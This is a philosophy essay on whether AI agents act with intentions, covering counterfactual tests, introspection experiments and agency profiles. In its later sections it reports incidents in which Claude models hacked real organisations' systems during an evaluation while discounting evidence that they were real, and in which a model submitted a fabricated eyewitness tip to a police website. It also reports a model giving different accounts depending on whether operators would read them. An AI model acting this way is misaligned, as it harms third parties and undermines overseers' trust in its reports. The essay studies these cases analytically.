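The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that minimal agency, as Barandiaran and his co-authors defined it in 2009, requires a system to maintain itself through its metabolism. By that definition, present-day artificial systems don't have even minimal agency. One reply is that we shouldn't try to find out whether nonliving things can act by starting with a definition that allows only living things to act.

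Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil avoid this problem by not requiring agents to be alive or conscious. In their model, what an agent does always depends on its surroundings, how it can interact with them, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They still concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, though they thought adding memory and tools might be a way to turn them into agents. So one can argue that a language model is not an agent without appealing to its lack of metabolism.

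A defender of the metabolic requirement can say that it explains what makes a bacterium's standards its own, and so does more than exclude machines. Anyone who drops the requirement needs another explanation. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest one themselves. They hold that people also form an identity through a network of habits that sustains itself as they act, and that this identity gives them standards beyond staying alive. Because they offer this alternative, the charge that they beg the question is less fair.

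Eko comes closer to meeting these conditions than a chatbot does. The 13 agents began with identical notes but diverged as each built on what it had written. One of them drew a figure on the ground in 25 sessions in a row, each time checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a new one, such as an anchor or a butterfly. This looks like a habit that keeps itself going, although it belongs to the whole program, because the model didn't change. The habit would have stopped if the program had stopped sending prompts, but it could still be the agent's own, because a person's habits also depend on a heartbeat that the person doesn't produce.

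## Whether AI systems act with intentions

When Ruth's AI agent clicks "Buy", the intention criterion counts the click as an action only if the agent meant to do something by it, such as order the novel. Ruth certainly meant to order it. But she also means her alarm clock to wake her, and the clock doesn't intend anything. There are at least three ways to test whether the agent has an intention of its own:

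- The predictive test asks whether we can reliably predict what the system does by treating it as having beliefs, desires and intentions.
- The internal-state test asks whether the right kind of state inside the system produces its behaviour.
- The counterfactual test asks whether the system would have acted differently if the act had not served the outcome in question.

The predictive and counterfactual tests fit the whole program best because they concern observable behaviour. Researchers who look for internal states usually look inside the model.

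### Predicting a system by its reasons

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. We assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. People do this with one another all the time. The strategy also works on a chess program, and expecting the program to save its queen is much quicker than tracing its calculations. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

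Ruth's agent does well on this test. We can predict that it will look for the "Buy" button if the shop moves it, and that it will try another edition or tell Ruth if the novel is out of stock. These responses involve different clicks, but they all make sense for something trying to get her the book.

A thermostat also passes this test, in a small way, since we can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is at 18. Dennett accepts this and sees no sharp line between thermostats and people. The difference is how much such descriptions help us predict behaviour. We can predict a thermostat just as well by describing its switch, but nobody could predict an AI agent's next click by working through the billions of numbers in its neural network.

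The predictive test relies on observers, who may be too ready to see intentions. Tidoni and colleagues (2025) studied how observers judge whether a finger moved by itself or somebody pulled it. Observers can't see the person's intention, so their judgement depends partly on the movement and partly on what they are inclined to see.

An invented example shows why such an inclination matters. Suppose observers watch 100 fingers that move by themselves and 100 that somebody pulls. They say "it moved by itself" about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. They have recognised most of the genuine cases, but 60 of their 150 positive verdicts, or 40 per cent, are wrong. If we showed them only pulled fingers, they would still see self-movement in 60 per cent of them. Similarly, if people had a strong bias towards seeing intention, most people's impression that an AI system acts intentionally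 would tell us little. Carruthers thinks people over-interpret even their own habits. Language models make the problem worse, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain what they mean to do.

This bias distorts impressions more than predictions, because someone who watches the agent and then explains its clicks by its goals can nearly always find a goal that fits. A prediction written down in advance, such as that the agent will search for the moved button, can turn out to be wrong. So the predictive test is informative only if we make the predictions beforehand and compare them with those of a simpler description, such as "it clicks wherever the word 'Buy' appears".

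### Would it have clicked anyway?

The counterfactual test depends less on impressions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates it with Alice, who waters her plants, which then grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. More generally, an agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed, some other act would have been just as good for the agent.

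Suppose Ruth's agent assigns 10 points to getting the book ordered, −1 to clicking and 0 to her bank balance. It can either click or do nothing.

| What we guarantee in advance | Value of clicking | Value of doing nothing | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | – |
| The book gets ordered | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Ruth's account ends up empty | 9 | 0 | No |

The agent would have no reason to click if the order were certain to go through anyway. But it would have just as much reason to click if the account were certain to end up empty regardless, so emptying the account was only a side effect.

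The formal definition has to deal with agents that act for several reasons at once, and with outcomes that depend on chance. It uses a causal model, which is a diagram showing how the agent's decision and chance events affect what the agent values. The agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing what to do. According to Ward and colleagues, it intentionally causes the outcomes O in a setting e (one way that the chance events could turn out) if there is an alternative policy π* such that:

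- E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π*, with Y fixed in W]

E[U | π] is the expected utility, or value to the agent, of following π. Y is a set of variables that includes O. For each variable in Y, W lists the settings in which we fix that variable at the value it would have had under π. The settings for O must include e. Y and W must be as small as possible, so that removing anything from either would make the inequality false.

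Y can contain several outcomes because guaranteeing just one may not change the agent's decision. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her, and the donation costs 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If we guarantee one benefit whether or not she donates, keeping the money is worth only 4, and she still donates. If we guarantee two, keeping the money is worth 8, and she doesn't donate. Each benefit belongs to a pair that would change her mind, so she intended all three. She didn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it is worth nothing to her and so isn't in any of the smallest sets that would change her mind.

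Ward and colleagues show why settings matter with a program that recommends videos. Half the time the viewer wants comedy, and half the time drama, but the viewer will always watch something addictive. The program scores 1 whenever the viewer watches and 0 otherwise. It always shows addictive videos, which scores an average of 1, while always showing comedy would score 0.5. If we guarantee that the viewer watches when in the mood for drama, always showing comedy also scores 1. So the program intended to make the viewer watch when in the mood for drama. Comparing it with always showing drama shows that it also intended to make the viewer watch when in the mood for comedy. Now suppose the viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The program didn't intend that, because it would have happened whatever the program showed.

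This definition depends on how the agent sees the world and what it values, both of which are hard to observe in an AI system. So there is also a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts in the best possible way and departs from its usual policy only when it gains from it.

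They apply the behavioural version to an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the program collected it many times. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept running to the right. By this test, the program had never intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in various places, changed course to reach the coin, so it counts as intending to get it. The predictive test alone could easily have missed this difference, because "it wants the coin" predicted both programs' behaviour perfectly as long as the coin was at the far right.

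The test is harder to use on language models. When a user asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, about taking aspirin for a possible heart attack, it told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive from French, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives.

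Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, much as the nephew in Chisholm's story didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Or the extra sentence may have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Researchers can move a coin without telling the program anything about coins, but they usually can't change a language model's situation without changing the words it reads.

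The behavioural version also attributes intentions to very simple systems. If we warm a room to 20 degrees by other means, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test it seems to have been switching on the heating with the intention of warming the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The test can also miss intentional acts that have no further purpose. Someone who knowingly drums their fingers for no reason may not be trying to bring about anything that we could guarantee in advance. The definition concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, so an act that doesn't meet it may still be intentional.

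### Goals that come from training

One way to exclude the thermostat is to ask where a system's goals come from. Patrick Butlin's "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024) bases an argument on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries various outputs, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. The program comes to produce certain outputs because of what they led to, without being told which to produce. This is at least part of what we mean when we say that somebody does something for its effects. A thermostat, by contrast, does not learn that switching on the heating warms the room.

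Butlin concludes that these systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He makes the stronger claim that we can reasonably say a system acts for reasons when it uses a model of its surroundings to predict and compare the outcomes of different acts.

The difference between learning from reward and looking ahead matters for intention. A program that has only learned which output to produce in which situation resembles Carruthers's coffee-maker, whose routine once served a goal and now runs without one. The rewards explain how the program came to behave as it does, but it need not now represent the reward or the outcome. What a program learns can also be far from what it was rewarded for. The CoinRun program that ignored the coin had been rewarded for reaching coins, but it had learned to run to the right.

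Many language models go through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text, so Butlin's argument gives some reason to think that their outputs are goal-directed. But Ruth's agent receives no reward when it clicks "Buy". To find an intention behind that click, we would need to find a state in the model that represents getting the book, or at least clicking the button, and that helps cause the click.

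### Asking a model whether it meant it

Researchers have begun to look for such states by inserting words into a model's answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the researcher shows a Claude model a sentence and asks which word comes to mind. The researcher then inserts a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and asks whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The model typically says, correctly, that it was an accident.

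The model could do this just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" is an odd answer. To find out whether anything else is involved, Lindsey altered the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Lindsey first recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a pattern associated with bread in particular. Lindsey then added this pattern while the model was processing the original sentence, before the inserted answer. The words in the conversation stayed the same, but the model now often accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say and made up a reason for it.

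Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model called its answer an accident. Three checks make the result more convincing:

- Adding the pattern for some other random word did not have the same effect, so the cause wasn't just that something had disturbed the network.
- Adding the pattern for "bread" *after* the inserted answer did not have the effect either.
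- The researcher tested whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the added pattern hadn't simply replaced what it was reading.

So the model's answer depends partly on its internal state before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and smaller in many others. These models often failed at related tasks. In a separate test, Lindsey told them that a "thought" might have been added to their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Even with the most favourable settings, the two best models detected and named the thought only about 20 per cent of the time.

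The measure in the "bread" experiment also slightly undercounts how often the model called its answer an accident, because Lindsey left out cases where the model first claimed that it had meant to say the word and then backed down. Each experiment used only one or a few wordings of the question.

Lindsey suggests that the state the model consults is its earlier prediction of its own next word. A prediction can have the same content as an intention. But an intention is like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, which sets the standard for what he buys, while a prediction is like the list of the detective who records what he buys. When "bread" conflicts with the model's earlier state, the model treats the word as the mistake, so in that respect the state works like the shopper's list. This is some evidence that the state is an intention, though the model may have learned from human conversation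 that people apologise when they say something odd.

The experiment also shows how the model can be wrong about itself. It hadn't produced the word "bread", but after the researcher added the matching pattern, it claimed it had meant to say the word. Its report is evidence about the earlier state, but not about whether that state led to the word.

### What later studies found

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice inserted text in more natural conversations. They asked low-stakes questions, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster video games, and kept those it answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer and asked the model whether all of its earlier words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending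 on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most helpful form of the question, it detected 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

Models also often returned to their usual answer without flagging the inserted text. Opus 4.5 did this in 28 per cent of cases when the insertion was a complete earlier reply. When the insertion was the opening of the current reply, it more often flagged the text but continued in the same direction, which it did in 28 per cent of cases. Returning to the usual answer resembles a person correcting a movement that someone has knocked off course, but the model may just have answered the question afresh, with no earlier intention to return to.

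How well models judged authorship in longer records depended on the model and the material. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling whether programming work was its own but did little better than chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful programming work. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Hidden formatting marks left by the researchers' software also revealed some insertions. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' apparent recognition of their own words partly reflects such clues.

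Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide more direct evidence of a stored plan. They gave Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, prompts such as "Think of a food" and asked it to explain why its choice was interesting. Across 50 attempts at each prompt, it chose the same topic far more often than the version trained only to predict text. They infer that the model settles on a topic before producing the first word.

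The researchers then inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" and asked the model whether the beginning of the answer was its own. The model reliably detected short insertions for five of the eight topics. But when the researchers replaced its stored processing of the request with its processing of "Describe haggis", it stopped detecting the insertion, although the visible text was the same. They could also make the model report that an answer it had produced was not its own, by changing the stored processing so that it no longer matched the answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with something it had stored beforehand.

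Some critics doubt that any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined the test in which models report added "thoughts". They included trials in which they pushed a model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt alone, without changing its activations. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have been detecting something unusual rather than a change to their internal states. This criticism applies less strongly to the "bread" experiment, where adding an equally unusual but irrelevant pattern did not have the same effect. Other studies have found an effect worth explaining in the test that Singh and colleagues criticise. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that separate parts of the network detect an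 added thought and identify it.

An agent can have an intention without being able to report it. A dog chasing somebody may intend to catch them without having any thoughts about its own intentions. If models turned out to be unable to introspect, we would lose one source of evidence about their intentions, but this would not show that they have none.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that looking for intentions in a language model is a mistake. The paper is mainly about moral responsibility, but two of its arguments also apply to intention.

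The first argument is that a model's words are about something only because people interpret them that way. Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is actually at 18°C, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet calls the thermometer's kind of meaning "derived", as opposed to "intrinsic", and thinks that language models have only the derived kind. They learn which words tend to follow which, and nothing in that process requires them to know what the words refer to. On this view, a model's intentionality (its capacity to have states that are about things) comes from its users and designers.

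The second argument concerns how a model produces text. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, which may look like the model changing its mind. Keshet replies that a random draw is not a decision, since nothing in it weighs the alternatives or commits to one. Models that write out their reasoning first are no different in this respect, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

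Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but it doesn't rule out choice either. A shopper who takes one of several identical soup tins picks it arbitrarily and still intends to buy soup. It matters how much the random draw of each word determines, and in the conversations that Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded, it usually determined very little. At a typical point in its own replies, Llama-3.1-70B was about as uncertain as if choosing among 1.02 equally likely words, compared with about 5.7 when reading ordinary web pages. If the model had already settled on a topic, the draw mostly determined the wording.

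Keshet's account of training is also incomplete because it covers only the first stage, in which models learn to predict the next word in existing text without practising on their own output. Some models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and receive rewards for them. We can't say that these models learn only which words tend to follow which, though their training doesn't show that their words have meaning for them.

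Functionalists, such as Hilary Putnam, reply more generally that a state is a belief or an intention because of what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. If a state in Ruth's agent arises from her request, settles which book to order, leads to a click and makes the agent try again when the click misses, it does much of what an intention does. On this view, it makes no difference that the state is a pattern of numbers rather than of nerve cells.

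Keshet answers that two systems can give the same outputs for the same inputs even if only one of them has states that mean anything to it. But most functionalists would agree, because they also care about what happens between input and output. A huge table listing an answer to every possible question might give the same answers as a person without having any of the person's states. Keshet and functionalists disagree about whether a state with the right causes and effects could still fail to mean anything *to the system*. Keshet thinks it could, and functionalists think this requires something beyond everything the state does.

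The comparison with a thermometer may be misleading, because nobody needs to interpret the agent's record of where the "Buy" button is for that record to guide the pointer. If the click lands in the wrong place, the agent may take a new screenshot, find the button and click again, whereas a thermometer can't do anything about a wrong reading. These differences make the agent's record less dependent on interpretation than the number on a thermometer's display, but they don't prove that the record means something to the agent.

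I think the evidence indicates that some models have states that form before the model answers, influence what it later accepts as its own, and may help shape the answer itself. Those are some of the features of an intention. But nobody has yet shown that such a state settles what an agent does over a long task, the way Ruth's plan to cook on Saturday settles when she goes shopping.

### When the exercise turned out to be real

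*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. In each case, the model's exercise was to retrieve a piece of secret text from an invented target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said then that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. If so, they resemble Davidson's officer, who means to sink the *Tirpitz* but sinks the *Bismarck*. If we assume for the sake of argument that the models have intentions, then entering a real company's system was something they did, because they meant to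 enter the system they were attacking. But they didn't do it intentionally under the description "entering a real company's system".

By September, Anthropic had decided that what the models had written did not justify such a strong claim about what they believed. Its investigators thought that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. The investigators showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and those copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1 per cent of its steps.

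An officer who ignores repeated signals that the ship is the *Bismarck* may still believe it is the *Tirpitz*, or he may have stopped caring which ship it is. To tell these apart, we need to know what he would have done if the signals had been harder to ignore. The investigators tested this with the model by going back to particular points in the record, changing the evidence and letting the model continue from there.

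At a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the researchers added signs that it was dealing with a real system. The share of runs in which it remarked that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent of runs with or without these signs. When the researchers instead added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never carried out the plan by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

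The model's belief that the exercise was a simulation made some difference, but less than its written reasoning would suggest. If the model had gone ahead only because it took the system to be simulated, serious doubt about that should have made it hesitate more often. It behaved more like an officer who will fire on a ship that might well be the wrong one, and who holds fire only when told plainly that it is the wrong ship.

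This still doesn't mean that the model intended to harm real companies. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. Even if her car were certain to burn anyway, Bob would still have his reason to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would. Likewise, harming a real company didn't help the model find the secret text, so by the counterfactual test the harm was at most a side effect that the model was prepared to risk.

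The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, like an officer who knows that the ship is the *Bismarck* but wrongly thinks he has orders to sink it. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised that it wasn't and stopped, as someone might who had acted on an honest mistake. But when the investigators reran the episode, it carried on with the attack in most runs.

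The investigators also questioned Mythos 5 at various points in the record, much as Anscombe would question a person. When it admitted that real harm was possible, they asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. It also admitted possible harm more often, in 27 per cent of cases instead of 13, when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. For Anscombe, a person's answer to "Why?" normally has a special authority. People give inconsistent answers too, but it is hard to give that authority to answers that depend so much on who might read them.

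When the investigators reminded the model to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A person who intends to stay within the rules of an exercise doesn't usually lose that intention after three more steps. The model seems to have persisted because of what it had just been doing, which is closer to Carruthers's example of a person who switches on the bathroom light and ends up brushing their teeth than to the stability that Bratman expects of plans.

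## Which AI actions are non-trivial, and what depends on the answer

If AI agents act when they click and type, nearly all their acts are small, like Ruth's. A small act can still be non-trivial if its consequences matter, if it belongs to an extended plan, if the agent chooses it for reasons, or if the agent endorses its motive for it. AI agents do much better on some of these measures than on others.

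### A false tip to the police

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. The model made up an eyewitness account of a real killing and submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

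The tip had almost no effect. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of misstep, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. It describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

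If only actual consequences count, the false tip was trivial, because a spam filter prevented the harm. But the model had no part in that, like the officer whose launch button has a loose wire. It would have clicked "Submit" in the same way if the tip had been going to reach a detective, where it might have wasted weeks of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

In the officer's case, we could look at the consequences he expected. That is harder with the model, which may have treated the form as an exercise and expected nothing to come of it. We could instead ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, as courts often do in negligence cases. By that standard, sending the police a false account of a murder is a serious act, whatever the model expected. But the standard measures how risky the act was, and we can learn little from it about the abilities of whoever performed it.

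### Forty-one per cent of the projects

The best evidence that AI agents can carry out extended work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the test. The median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare this with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's score is the percentage of projects that pass.

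The best score was 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores show that agents can now often stay on track through a long task. An agent designing a building has to make drawings that fit together and remember the client's requirements while it works on each one. In Michael Bratman's terms, it has to fill in a partial plan and rule out options that conflict with it.

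However, the index measures finished work, not planning. In the July tests, developers had added a second agent that played a demanding client, checking each delivery against the brief and sending it back with faults to fix. Some of the persistence therefore came from how the developers had arranged the program. People also rely on editors and checklists, so the program as a whole may still have had a plan. Projects that take people longer also turned out not to be reliably harder for AI, so we can't infer from a high score how far ahead an agent can plan.

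The index may also make agents look more dependable than they are in an ordinary job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A freelancer's plans also extend beyond the project. She takes the job to pay her rent or build a portfolio, and she may turn down another job because of it. The agent's plan starts with the brief and ends with the delivery. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, whose freedom lies mainly in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. By this measure, a click in a 20-hour project is non-trivial, but the plan it belongs to is short by human standards.

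### Is a random draw a way of picking?

People pick when they are indifferent between the options, as a shopper does when taking one of several identical tins of soup. Ruth's agent may also be picking when it orders one of two identical copies of the novel at the same price. Keshet objects that the software's random draw from a model's probabilities is not a decision, but picking isn't a decision on the merits either.

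Picking can involve randomness but doesn't require it. If Schurger and his colleagues are right, random fluctuations in the brain largely determine when people make arbitrary movements, but people still make those movements. A shopper who always takes the tin on the left is also picking, and an AI agent whose software always outputs the most probable word might be too.

Picking requires indifference, and equal probabilities don't establish that. A model might give two very different job candidates a 50 per cent chance each because it has no settled view of them, not because it rates them equally. Philosophers use a small improvement to one option to distinguish indifference from being torn. A shopper who is indifferent between two tins will take the one with 5p off, but someone torn between careers in law and music usually won't choose law just because a firm offers another £50 a year.

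We could run the same test on an AI agent. The numbers here are invented:

| Options | Chance of taking A | Small improvement to A | New chance of taking A | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of a novel | 50% | £1 off | 98% | The agent was indifferent, so it had been picking |
| Two very different job candidates | 50% | Can start a day earlier | 52% | The agent was not indifferent, so it had not been picking |

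An agent can be indifferent between options and still be more likely to pick one than another. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them. An AI agent that usually takes the first item in a list may be picking in the same biased way.

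The answer also depends on what we count as the agent. The model only supplies the probabilities, and separate software makes the draw. If the agent is the model alone, the draw is more like a shop assistant handing the shopper a tin than the shopper picking one. If the agent is the whole program, the draw is part of how it settles on a copy, and there is no good reason to deny that it can pick. Whether it also *chooses* to order the novel depends on whether it has its own reason to do so, which returns us to the unsettled question of its intentions.

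### Can a goal that someone else supplied be an agent's own?

A reluctant addict buys a drug out of a desire the addict disowns. An AI agent could presumably endorse or disown the goal of ordering a novel only if that goal could be the agent's own. But Ruth supplied the goal, and developers trained the model to pursue the goals that users supply.

An outside origin can't be enough to disqualify a goal, because people get many of their values from parents and teachers they didn't choose. In a harder case, described by Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana creates a human embryo and arranges its make-up so that the adult it becomes, Ernie, will do one particular thing 30 years later. Ernie grows up, thinks the matter over in the normal way, and does it. Some philosophers conclude that Ernie didn't act freely. Others reply that everyone's character has causes they didn't choose, and that planned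 causes make Ernie no less free than unplanned ones would. An AI developer shapes a model's goals much as Diana shapes Ernie, but can't foresee what the model will do with them.

Perhaps a goal becomes someone's own because of what they later do with it, such as examining it and deciding to keep or change it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, follows Frankfurt's work on desires about desires and treats this kind of self-reflection as a condition of being a person. Ward knew of no research testing AI systems for it and thought it unclear whether any could do it.

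To test whether a model endorses its goals, it would be better to look for effects on its behaviour than just to ask it, because the training that gave it the goals also shaped what it says about them. If a model says it gives no weight to flattery, we could flatter it in the middle of a long, unrelated task and see whether its work changes. In Bratman's terms, this would test whether the model has a self-governing policy or has only described one. The cybersecurity incidents are discouraging, since a reminder to attack only the named systems lost much of its effect on Claude Mythos 5 within three steps.

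The false tip shows why it matters to separate a goal's origin from its endorsement. Claude Haiku 4.5 came up with the task of contacting the police itself, so in one sense the goal was more its own than ordering a novel would have been. But a model can invent a task on request without endorsing it, just as a student can make up a sentence for a grammar exercise without believing it or caring about it.

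### Profiles instead of a threshold

An AI agent can do well on plans and badly on endorsement, so a single threshold for non-trivial agency would hide most of what we want to know. Several recent accounts therefore grade agents on multiple dimensions separately.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales, each running from 0 to 5:

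- Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A system with limited powers over physical objects gets a 3, and so does one with greater powers that can affect the world only through people.
- Goal complexity runs from pursuing one goal directly to generating new goals without limit.
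- Generality runs from mastering a single task to mastering every kind of human thinking.

AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 each for efficacy and generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, but only 2 for generality. There is no need to decide which is more of an agent overall.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of possible acts, making decisions, planning, learning and autonomy. On their account, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust is an agent with a low profile, but a speck of dust blowing along the same path isn't an agent. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) summarises Leonard Dung's "agency profile"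 as having five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons).

These accounts cover the four meanings of non-triviality unevenly:

| Meaning of non-triviality | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences that matter | Efficacy | None of the seven | Efficacy |
| Extended plans | Goal complexity | Planning | Planning |
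| Choice for reasons | No separate scale | Expectation and decision-making | Intentionality |
| Endorsement | No separate scale | None of the seven | No separate dimension |

None of the three lists includes endorsement, although Chai and Railton mention self-reflection among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have no scale for reasons. They based their framework on seven definitions of agents from computer science, and it doesn't require agents to have mental states like humans'.

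Claude Fable 5.2, running as an agent with computer tools, might get the following grades on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. The grades for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, are the ones they gave it.

| Dimension | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Fable 5.2 | Reason for the newer model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 or 4 | It can finish some projects without help, but a developer may require a person to approve important steps |
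| Efficacy | 3 | 3 | It works through similar kinds of tools |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 | It can divide a large project into many sub-goals, but people usually supply the overall goal |
| Generality | 3 | 3 or 4 | It works in many fields, but it still fails most of the index's projects |

The two profiles are almost the same, which is a weakness of the scales. The best agent of October 2025 passed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5.2 passes 41.3 per cent, yet Fable 5.2's grade for goal complexity is no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The scales can distinguish a Go program from a car, but they are too coarse to distinguish one year's AI agents from the next year's.

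The efficacy scale also fits computer-use agents badly. Its three categories are simulated surroundings, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which a system affects the world only through people. A police website fits none of these, because the false tip entered real records without the model touching a physical object and without anybody reading or approving the tip. A fourth category, for real but digital surroundings, would help.

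Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile describes a particular arrangement and can change with it. The same model would get a lower efficacy grade if its developer took away its web browser. This makes sense for regulation, which aims to match safeguards to risk. It would be a strange way to decide what the model deserves, because taking away someone's tools doesn't make them matter less.

### Who answers for the false tip?

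Anthropic may have done something wrong in the Philadelphia case. The model may have too, but only if it is a moral agent, meaning something whose acts can be morally right or wrong.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a low bar for agency in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). Their agents need three features, which Ranisch and Salloch list as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Roughly, an agent and its surroundings must affect each other, and the agent must be able to change its own state without outside prompting and change the rules it follows through experience. Such an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mental states. Floridi and Sanders count search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents because the dogs save lives, even though the search is only a game to them.

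They distinguish holding something accountable, which means identifying it as the source of a harm and correcting it, from holding it responsible, and they don't conclude that dogs or programs deserve blame. On this view, the right response to a harmful program is to modify, disconnect or delete it. Anthropic's response is consistent with this, since Fortune reports that the company was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

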